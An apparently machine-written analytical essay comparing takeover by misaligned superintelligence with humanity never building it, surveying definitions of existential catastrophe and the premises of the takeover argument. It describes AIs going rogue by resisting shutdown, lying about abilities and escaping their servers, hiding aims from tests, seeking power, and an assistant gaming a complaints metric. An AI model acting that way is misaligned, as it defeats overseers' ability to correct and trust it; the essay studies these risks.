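# Two ways advanced AI could fail humanity: superintelligence with harmful goals, and superintelligence never built

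## The two outcomes and the ideas needed to compare them

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. Writers on AI risk have described two ways humanity could lose most of its future. In the first, people build a superintelligence with harmful goals and it gains lasting power over the future. In the second, humanity survives but never builds superintelligence, and so misses whatever good it could have done. Philosophers call losses on this scale existential catastrophes, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

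In 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, wrote that the two worst outcomes are to "rush to ASI and destroy ourselves" and to "never build ASI at all in humanity's entire future history", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He was responding to an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on that interview, reproduces his remarks. Bensinger called both outcomes catastrophically bad, though he thought society much more likely to be too careless than too careful. He distinguished never building superintelligence from building it far too late because of excessive caution, which he considered moderately bad and fairly realistic.

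The first outcome is informally called the "bad god". Comparisons between AI and gods are fairly common. For example, interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* (2023) adapts Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic to argue that sufficiently advanced AIs with wills of their own would be indistinguishable from gods. The nickname conveys the imbalance of power but is misleading about motive, since an AI could do great harm without hating anyone if its goals left too little room for people.

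### Superintelligence

A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, but it is superhuman only at chess and cannot plan a wedding or run a hospital. A single superintelligence would outdo the best humans at chess, medical diagnosis and negotiation.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task where that is possible. The words "where that is possible" exclude games like tic-tac-toe, which an ordinary adult already plays perfectly. A system can meet this definition without being as capable as the laws of nature allow, and Carlsmith calls one that only just meets it a "minimal superintelligence". The distinction matters for safety because people who can control a minimal superintelligence may be unable to control its successors.

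MIRI's definition puts more weight on practical power. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its views, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". It uses the board game Go to suggest that AI might move quickly from human level to far beyond it. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. Running a company or a laboratory offers no such quick and reliable score, so the example is better evidence of how fast AI can improve at a single task than of how fast general ability will grow.

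Many writers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually for AI that can match humans in all areas. The line between AGI and superintelligence is blurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does not draw it, saying that his arguments do not depend on where it falls.

### Alignment and misalignment

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest train that arrives before ten. An aligned assistant books that train or reports that there isn't one. An assistant is misaligned if it has a goal or disposition that its makers did not intend. For example, a shop might train an assistant to keep customers happy but score it on how few complaints they make, and the assistant might learn to make the complaints form hard to find. This reduces complaints without making customers happier.

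Bostrom, in a newspaper interview quoted in Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values*, defined alignment as ensuring that AI systems are "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". The UK Prime Minister's Office uses a looser version in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where the first of four guardrails is that "AI does what we want". The two are not equivalent. Belshaw asks who "we" are, and points out that for now private companies are building AI. An AI that faithfully carries out a bad company's wishes counts as aligned on Bostrom's definition, even though the public might want something else entirely.

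Most misaligned systems do limited damage. The shop, for example, can find the hidden form and retrain the assistant. Carlsmith describes how the damage could become irreversible. He says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers that hold it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which this happens on such a scale, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. Many AIs with different aims could end up with all the power between them, even while competing with one another.

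Carlsmith's framework also covers the second outcome. He separates two goals, Safety (avoiding loss of control) and Benefits (gaining access to the main good things superintelligence could do). He calls achieving both "victory" and achieving Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. In his terms, people who build no superintelligent agents have "avoided" the alignment problem, as humanity has so far.

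Humanity might still get the benefits of superintelligence without building it. Carlsmith lists other possible routes to them, including narrower AI systems, detailed computer emulations of human brains, and biological enhancement of human thinking. These might be slower or more expensive. Any estimate of how much humanity would lose by never building superintelligence therefore needs an argument about how much of the benefit these substitutes could provide.

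### Three meanings of "never"

People who talk about never building superintelligence may be making a prediction, judging an outcome, or recommending a course of action. These are easy to confuse, as happened in the reaction to Bostrom's 2023 interview.

Bostrom predicted in that interview that fear of AI was unlikely to lead to a permanent ban, though less unlikely than a year before. He also judged that it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI. He did not recommend racing ahead, and said that people should still be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. Yet one widely shared post, which *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces, announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now feared that a herd mentality would crush the technology. He had expressed some regret and warned of a small chance of a very bad result, but readers of the post could easily have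 concluded, wrongly, that he had changed sides.

The commentator's own position shows that someone can think an outcome unlikely and tragic and still choose it over the alternative. He puts the chance of never building AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming that the technology is not too difficult and that civilisation survives the next few decades. He agrees with Bostrom that never building it would be tragic. But he would choose that over building AGI soon at the level of danger he expects. He would switch only if the risk of everyone dying fell to some level that he places above 2% and far below 50%.

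Someone can consistently call an outcome terrible and still prefer it to something worse. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise say that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they urge everyone to stay as far from superintelligence as possible for now. A politician who recommends "never" may have no view on whether the resulting future would be good. When US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in December 2026, he allowed that experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). His argument is about risk and leaves open how much humanity would lose by stopping.

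### Counting existing people and counting future people

How bad each outcome is depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, we judge a choice by how it affects everyone now alive, not just ourselves. On an impersonal view, we count all the value the future could hold, including the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice.

Bostrom gives a simple calculation from the person-affecting side. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of that x. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching whenever

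(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The two views can disagree when the alternative to launching today is launching later rather than never. Suppose, for illustration, that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that two centuries of safety research would cut this to 1%. For people alive today, launching today is worth 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting is worth about 40, because nearly all of them would die before the launch. The person-affecting view therefore favours launching today by a wide margin.

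On the impersonal view, the chance that humanity gets its long future at all matters most. Launching today gives an 80% chance. Waiting gives a 99% chance, provided no other disaster destroys civilisation in the meantime. If the chance of such a disaster is 5%, waiting still gives 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, so waiting is better. Bostrom made the general point in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they reduce existential risk.

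The impersonal view does not always favour caution. Suppose the choice is now or never, and a future without superintelligence would hold only a tenth of the value of a future in which it goes well. Then the impersonal view favours launching too, because an 80% chance of the full value is worth more than a guaranteed tenth of it. The same is true as long as the risk is below 90%. A long delay and a permanent one can look similar to people alive today, who will not see the end of either, but on the impersonal view they are close to opposites.

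These particular numbers don't deserve much confidence. Bostrom gives the same warning about his own numbers in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but left that for future work that "might never get done".

### Pauses, moratoria and bans

Proposals to stop AI development differ in whether and how the stop is meant to end. A pause has a planned end, which can be a date or a condition. Bostrom favours a short pause in many of his scenarios. Developers would move quickly until they had AGI, then spend some months or a few years studying the actual system before deploying it fully. An indefinite moratorium has no fixed end, though its supporters may expect to lift it one day. A permanent ban is meant never to end.

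Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Their proposal is therefore better described as an indefinite moratorium than as a permanent ban. They reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it as a "false dichotomy".

A single law can also contain more than one kind of halt. The bill that Sanders and his allies presented in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*). If nobody ever agreed that the safeguards were good enough, that pause would become an indefinite moratorium. The ban could prove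 temporary, since a later Congress could repeal it.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter of 29 November 2026 that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far it would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs, and the transcript appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) lists some of the letter's figures. The AI company Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, and the independent evaluator METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result. Alignment has not kept up.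 *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A handful of companies are therefore making decisions that would affect everyone, and elected politicians have begun to say that those decisions are theirs to make. Burnham says that governments must shape the future of AI, and legislators in both the US and the UK have proposed bans on superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). But when more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban, his government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

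## Existential catastrophe, extinction and misalignment told apart

Misalignment is a fault in an AI system, and extinction is the end of a form of life. Whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future is lost, and most of it can be lost without any extinction or misalignment. Legislators who proposed bans on superintelligence in 2026 hoped to prevent a catastrophe, but under what is probably the most-cited definition of an existential catastrophe, a permanent ban could be one, even if nobody died and every AI behaved exactly as its makers intended. This sounds odd mainly because people often treat existential catastrophe, extinction and misalignment as one thing.

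### Bostrom's definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent, so a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify. It would be horrible, he wrote, but humanity could recover from it. A small nuclear war between India and Pakistan might destroy whole cities and still not qualify.

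Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", by which he meant a society with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. In a shriek, some kind of posthuman world arrives but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

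This scheme makes becoming posthuman a condition of success, which plenty of readers would reject. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used a different yardstick, technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve in production and control over nature. He also reworded the definition. Under the new wording, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth suffers a premature extinction, or a "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new scheme has four classes:

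- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good (unrecovered collapse), level off (plateauing), or keep collapsing and rebuilding (recurrent collapse).
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is hopelessly flawed and beyond repair. It might never put its technology to good use (unconsummated realisation), or do so at first on a footing that cannot last (ephemeral realisation).
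- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why Bostrom's definition needs the word "premature". Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Greaves regards as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition.

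Bostrom remarks that his definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, so calling permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe leaves open whether humanity should choose it. In 2002, however, he wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. The later position is better for comparing the two outcomes, because people who disagree about whether to stop AI can use the same term for what humanity might lose by stopping. His definition still depends on values, because it includes the word "desirable".

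### Where the two outcomes belong

Never building superintelligence looks like a case of permanent stagnation, specifically plateauing. Bostrom's 2002 list of crunches included two versions of it, one in which the technology proves too difficult and one in which a world government or another stable social order blocks further progress. He thought then that crunches were much less likely than bangs, but said they would need a closer look if technological progress slowed a lot.

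Never building superintelligence is not quite the same as stagnation, which means never reaching technological maturity. If emulated human brains or biologically enhanced people could take humanity to maturity, a world without superintelligent AI would not count as stagnant. A civilisation that had cured cancer, ended poverty and settled Mars might still be well short of maturity, and if it never got there it would count as stagnant. But it might have kept most of what makes the future worth having, in which case its loss would not be "drastic" and the general definition would not apply. Anyone who calls the permanent absence of superintelligence a catastrophe therefore needs to show that the shortfall in technology is also a large shortfall in value.

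A takeover by misaligned superintelligence is harder to classify, because "humanity" in Bostrom's scheme means Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes the AI. If the AI killed every human being, most people would call that extinction, but under Bostrom's definition humanity would not be extinct as long as the AI survived. Ord also uses the word broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him saying that his focus on humanity is not supposed to exclude "successors to Homo sapiens".

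On a literal reading, the takeover is usually a flawed realisation, because the AI reaches technological maturity but uses it for something worthless. Bostrom gave a similar example in 2013, in which machines without conscious experience replace biological minds, so a rich and capable civilisation has nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. If the AI kills everyone and then breaks down before reaching maturity, the result is extinction even on the broad reading.

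The 2002 paper lists much the same AI twice. Among the bangs is a "badly programmed superintelligence", which might be asked to solve a mathematical problem and turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Among the shrieks is a "flawed superintelligence", which takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. In a footnote, Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He says this would be a shriek if the AI itself counted as a form of posthumanity, and might be a whimper if the AI was too limited for that. But the footnote is attached to his list of crunches and makes more sense as a remark about crunches.

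Greaves would define extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, meaning that its experiences can go well or badly for it. By this definition, an AI without sentience that killed everyone would cause an extinction, whatever it built afterwards. A sentient AI would be a possible successor, and we would have to ask how good its existence was. Greaves also accepts that if an AI without sentience wiped out humanity and went on to create huge numbers of other beings with good lives, that need not be an existential catastrophe, though many people will find this hard to accept. It would still be the worst mass killing in history. The term "existential catastrophe" concerns how much value the future holds from an impartial point of view, so it is a poor guide to how wrong an act was.

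For many purposes the choice of class makes no difference, because the loss is existential either way. It matters a lot when someone quotes a probability, because a forecaster who read the definition literally could assign a low probability to "extinction" from AI while expecting an AI to kill everyone.

### Misalignment and catastrophe as separate questions

We can ask of any scenario whether some AI is misaligned, and separately whether an existential catastrophe happens. The answers combine in four ways.

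| | No existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Some AI is misaligned** | A shop's assistant hides the complaints form, and the shop retrains it | A misaligned superintelligence gains lasting power and wrecks the future |
| **No AI is misaligned** | An assistant books the cheapest train, as its user asked | A tyrant rules for ever through an obedient superintelligence; or humanity never builds superintelligence and loses most of its potential |

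Misaligned AI belongs in the top left as long as people can limit the damage, even if the damage is not trivial. For example, Carlsmith does not count it as a full loss of control if rogue AIs end up controlling only a fraction of civilisation, though the people living in that fraction would have fully lost control.

People tend to forget the bottom right cell. Bostrom described the tyrant in 2002 as a small group that controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and forms a stable world government that reflects only the group's own values. The AI does what its owners want. In a smaller example from Carlsmith, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army, and the general invades a neighbouring country. If the dictator intended this kind of power-seeking, the AI has not gone rogue, however bad the invasion is. It goes rogue if it ignores the dictator's instructions or refuses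 to hand the army back. Carlsmith also imagines a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. If that AI succeeded, humanity would die out because the AI did what its makers intended.

Ord calls a permanent tyranny an "unrecoverable dystopia", a world with its civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". It is one of his three main types of existential catastrophe, along with extinction and unrecoverable collapse. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

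A world that has permanently given up superintelligence doesn't fit easily into any of Ord's three types. People are alive and civilisation is running, so it would have to be a dystopia, and a desired one, since most people might be glad of the halt. But it is strange to say that a peaceful and fairly prosperous world has taken a terrible form. Ord's general definition could still cover it, because the loss might be enormous compared with what was possible. The two entries in the bottom right cell need quite different kinds of evidence. People living under a tyranny can see that something is wrong, but judging the loss from a permanent halt requires a comparison with a future nobody has seen.

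### Two hard cases

Suppose humanity halts AI development for 1,000 years, then builds superintelligence with good results. The halt was not permanent, so on Bostrom's definition it was not by itself an existential catastrophe. If civilisation could have lasted 100 million years, the delay used up 0.001% of that time.

But something else may go wrong during the wait. Suppose that building superintelligence at the start of a 1,000-year delay would have been safe and would have ended humanity's other dangers, which carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving the delay is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The delay therefore reduces the future's expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their likelihood) by about 63%. Greaves says that the "large fraction" an existential catastrophe destroys might be 90%, but that 50%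 would also be reasonable. This delay is a catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. If the yearly risk is only 0.01%, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving, and the delay is not a catastrophe at either threshold. So we can learn little from the length of a halt without knowing the yearly risk.

Bostrom noted in 2002 that much of what we want from a posthuman future may be for people now alive to see it. If so, even a smooth transition 80 years from now would be a shriek, unless medicine had extended those people's lives or they had preserved themselves by freezing. He left open whether this premise is true, but anyone who accepts it should regard the 1,000-year halt as a catastrophe from the start, whatever the yearly danger.

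In the other hard case, AIs take over without killing anyone and keep humans comfortable but powerless. Carlsmith counts this as a loss of control if the AIs seized power in ways their makers did not intend, no matter how pleasant life is afterwards. He does not count it as one if people handed over power without being manipulated or coerced and the AIs never went rogue. He adds that a voluntary handover can still be bad, and that writers on alignment have too often treated the two problems as one.

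Under Bostrom's definition, whether this outcome is an existential catastrophe depends mainly on what else the AIs do with the future. How it came about is irrelevant, and the humans' comfort is a small factor. Little may be lost if the AIs fill the future with flourishing minds, but if they fill it with calculating devices, a few billion contented people on one planet do not make up for the loss. This follows from measuring catastrophe by total value, but that measure ignores whether humans still get to decide what happens to them, which many people care about.

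Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss that concern at more length in *AI Survival Stories*. They distinguish loss of autonomy, in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, from loss of control, in which AIs hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They count loss of autonomy as a failure to survive, along with extinction and a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, but they do not count loss of control alone. On their view, humanity survives if AIs seize the Earth and leave people to flourish in a kind of "wildlife refuge", or if people end up worshipping the AIs as some people worship gods, which they say need not be a horrible life. But people who can never leave the refuge, and whose keepers could close it at any time, may well have lost their meaningful choices, in which case the refuge would be a failure to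 survive by their own definition.

### Plateaus as a way of surviving

The same three philosophers start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers describe four such "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research needed to make AI that powerful. If neither happens, humanity can still survive through alignment, where the AIs' goals keep them from destroying us, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to destroy us.

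"Extremely powerful" here means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, which may not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that millions of AIs with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could be enough. A plateau may therefore have to be well below superintelligence to keep humanity safe. They describe cultural plateaus at several heights. The mildest keeps fairly powerful systems but bans research into anything stronger. A more radical one bans machine learning altogether, and the most radical bans artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. The taxonomy counts both a world without computers and a world that stopped at today's chatbots as survival, although humanity would give up far more in the first.

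The difference from Bostrom's classification is clear in their arithmetic. They treat the four stories as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

On those numbers, there is a 50% chance of a technical plateau and a further 25% chance of a cultural one. A reader who follows Bostrom, and assumes that any plateau would last forever and keep humanity far below its potential, should add this 75% to the 6.25% and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 81.25%. Both readers agree on the facts and differ only on whether plateaus count as success or failure. The real gap between their estimates is probably smaller, because Cappelen and colleagues look only a few thousand years ahead, and a plateau could end after that.

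They invite readers to substitute their own terms and say that the choice doesn't substantively affect the arguments. That seems right if a reader merely wants a stricter or looser definition of "destroyed", but not if the reader thinks a permanent plateau is itself an existential catastrophe, because two of the four ways of surviving would then count as failures.

### Carlsmith's taxonomy

Carlsmith avoids this clash by treating Safety, which means avoiding a loss of control, separately from Benefits. He calls achieving both "victory", achieving Safety alone "costly non-failure", and not achieving Safety "failure".

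He then separately distinguishes avoiding, handling and solving the problem. People avoid it if they build no superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and stay safe, but cannot safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities. For instance, they might be able to trust the agents only with mathematics, or only inside very restrictive environments. They solve it if they build the agents, stay safe, and can safely get them to use those abilities, and so gain the benefits.

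| | Victory: Safety and Benefits | Costly non-failure: Safety only |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding** | Emulated brains or narrower AIs provide the main benefits | Humanity halts and finds no good substitute |
| **Handling** | Confined agents do some tasks, and other kinds of thinking do the rest | The agents stay confined, and nothing else provides the main benefits |
| **Solving** | People safely use the agents' main abilities | Impossible by definition |

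In Carlsmith's terms, never building superintelligence can be a victory or a costly non-failure, depending on how good the substitutes are. This is more informative than calling it survival or catastrophe, because it shows that the dispute depends on the quality of the substitutes. Carlsmith notes that getting some of the benefits is very different from getting none, but his two labels don't measure how much is lost in a costly non-failure. He also doesn't try to assess in detail how much risk the benefits would justify.

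He gives a reason to doubt that Safety without Benefits is stable. Humanity is in that position now and could still lose control of AI. Some of the benefits he cares about most are what he calls transition benefits, meaning safe superintelligent help with designing the next AIs, coordinating governments and dealing with other urgent dangers. Such an AI might also tell people that it can't make the next generation safe. A society that gives up all the benefits also gives up this help, so it may be less able to stay safe later.

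"Victory" in Carlsmith's sense can still be bad overall, as he says in a note. Benefits requires only that some humans have access to what superintelligence could do. People who could use it to cure cancer but choose not to still have Benefits, and so does a totalitarian regime that uses superintelligence mainly for bad ends. The tyrant with an obedient AI has therefore achieved victory on the alignment problem while causing what Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe.

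Solving the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense does not guarantee that humanity survives the next few years. One developer might learn to use its superintelligence safely after another developer's rogue AI has already escaped. Carlsmith also deliberately does not require that people can make the most powerful possible AIs safe, keep up with reckless competitors, or prevent a loss of control for the first few decades, let alone forever. Nor does he require that their AIs fully share the values people would endorse after long reflection. He thinks safe superintelligent help would be useful in pursuing any of these goals, so he treats getting it as the first target.

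### The dispute over "potential"

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by lost potential, and Greaves argues that "potential" can be understood in more than one way. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible, but hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover should plainly count as an existential catastrophe, yet on this reading no potential has been lost, because the best possible future is as good as it was before.

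In a note, Ord considers another reading, in which potential is the value we should expect if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not follow the best course.

These two readings matter even more when superintelligence is never built. If humanity bans it and every later generation keeps the ban, though any of them could safely lift it, the best possible future remains open throughout, and so does the future that the best course would bring. Humanity fails to use its potential but never loses it. A misaligned superintelligence that has killed everyone or taken all the power leaves no such choice. On either reading, one could reasonably call the takeover an existential catastrophe but not the self-imposed halt.

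Greaves prefers to measure the loss by expected value directly. She counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of the value we should expect humanity's future to hold. Leaving out the requirement that the loss be permanent, an event C qualifies if

E − E_C > α × (E − E_X),

where E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C is its expected value if C happened, and E_X is its expected value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. The number α is the threshold, such as 50% or 90%. Extinction thus serves as the benchmark, which works only if premature extinction really would be enormously bad. Greaves acknowledges that some philosophers deny this.

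Working out E_C takes care, because an event can be terrible news without doing harm. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and the public later finds out. People then expect a worse future, but the damage was done by the takeover, not the discovery. Greaves therefore holds fixed whatever came before C and asks what C would cause, rather than what we would learn from it. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging.

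Under her formula, a permanent ban on superintelligence can be an existential catastrophe. Let a future in which superintelligence goes well be worth 100, a future without it 10, and extinction 0. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people build it and it goes well, a 30% chance that they build it and everyone dies, and a 10% chance that they never build it. The expected value of the future is then 60 + 0 + 1 = 61. A ban that was certain to last forever would lower this to 10. That is a loss of 51 out of 61, or 84%, so the ban is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%.

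If superintelligence were more dangerous, there might be a 9% chance that people build it and it goes well, and an 81% chance that they build it and everyone dies. The expected value would then be 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, the same as under the ban, so the ban would not lower it. If the danger were greater still, the ban would raise the expected value of the future. A large enough rise would make the ban what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe", the good counterpart of an existential catastrophe.

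Bostrom's scheme would classify the world under the ban as permanent stagnation in all of these cases, because his classes describe where humanity ends up. Greaves's formula compares that outcome with what we had reason to expect. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a ban would be an existential catastrophe only because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

A ban takes effect on a particular day, but humanity might also never get round to building superintelligence, with no treaty, no collapse and no identifiable moment when the future was lost. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* discusses whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event, and whether it has to look catastrophic. Greaves says it is natural, though not compulsory, to treat the failure ever to achieve something as a "non-event". Her example is settling space. One might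 call the first lasting settlement a eucatastrophe and still deny that never settling is a catastrophe, while an event that made settlement much less likely could count as one. By the same reasoning, a binding global ban could be an existential catastrophe even if a slow drift into the same future was not. It is hard to see why this distinction should matter to someone living in that future, but it matters to people deciding what to do now, because they can vote against a treaty and have no obvious way to do the same with a gradual drift.

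Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, propose studying human extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of what extinction would mean morally and which forms of society are better, rather than settling those questions in a definition. Researchers would still treat an AI that killed everyone as a central case. Whether a society without superintelligence had missed its potential would become an ethical question, on which people with different ideas of a good future would probably disagree.

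Greaves agrees that premature extinction is a useful idea on its own, and people can recognise it without first agreeing on values. But she thinks it is too narrow, because it excludes outcomes that may be about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. She points out that even people who do not think human extinction would be very bad are likely to want a word for such outcomes.

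## Superintelligence with harmful goals: how it could come about and what would be lost

The case for expecting a takeover by misaligned superintelligence has five premises. People build superintelligent agents. Training fails to give some of these agents the goals their makers intended. Power is useful for most goals, so the misaligned agents seek it. Nobody corrects them in time. Humanity never gets back the power they take.

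MIRI gives a version of this argument in *The Problem*, adding that AI progress won't stop at human level. It concludes that we should expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. But each of the five premises has serious critics, and some of their objections are stronger than others.

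### Building agents

An agent is an AI that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A system that only answers questions has fewer opportunities to seek power, so one way to resist the argument is to deny that anyone needs to build superintelligent agents. Carlsmith suggests possible substitutes for superintelligence, including AIs that aren't agents, fast agents that are only somewhat better than people, and agents that care only about short-term results. If slow experiments and construction are the main limits on progress, he says, full superintelligence might have a fairly small advantage over these weaker systems.

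Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute doubts that developers will refrain from building AI that can act on its own. In a talk published as Nielsen (2025), *ASI existential risk*, he points out that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work "better" for their owners when they have this autonomy. The market rewards autonomy more than it rewards safety. So far he seems to be right, since companies now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. If superintelligence is possible, it would be surprising if nobody built a superintelligent agent, and the rest of the argument requires only a few.

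### Goals that nobody intended

For years, the usual reason to expect misalignment was that human values are too complicated to write down, and that a machine told to maximise something simpler would sacrifice whatever was left out. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the MIRI paper) argued that language models had weakened this worry. He wrote that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. When it failed people, it was usually because it couldn't do what they wanted, and only rarely because it had misunderstood them.

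A common reply is that an AI, like a con artist, can know what people value without caring about it. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, who said that GPT-4 also acts on its understanding. He accepted that an AI could in theory behave well while hiding its real aims. But he thought this depended on its motives carrying over badly to new situations, and he saw no strong reason to expect that if its other properties carried over well.

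An AI may correct its false beliefs more readily than goals its makers didn't intend. If it has a false belief about chemistry, its experiments will fail and it can learn from them. But an AI with an unintended goal may pursue it successfully for years without getting any sign that something is wrong. Only its makers can correct the goal, and they have to notice the problem first.

Developers also can't safely run the most important test, which is to see how an AI behaves the first time it has a real chance of seizing power. Giving it that chance would mean taking the risk they want to measure. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith's plan for safe motivations begins with making AIs follow instructions on safe inputs, where they couldn't succeed, and developers can check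 this as often as they like. They can also stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but an AI clever enough to be dangerous may be clever enough to spot the fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepts much of Barnett's evidence but remains "very worried" about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), he writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He finds it a close call whether he would rather trust what an older model, Claude 3 Opus, would want after ideal reflection or what a median human would want, and says he would probably pick Claude.

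These positions are compatible. Barnett's point is a good answer to the claim that machines can't learn what humans value. It is also some evidence that ordinary training produces decent behaviour, but that evidence weakens the more future AIs differ from today's in ability and in what they could get away with.

### The usefulness of power

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. More computers, money to buy them, and not being switched off would all help it do so. They would also help an AI whose goal is to cure diseases or make paperclips. This is the idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. Carlsmith claims only that a wide variety of advanced agents might have incentives to go rogue, because power is useful for so many goals.

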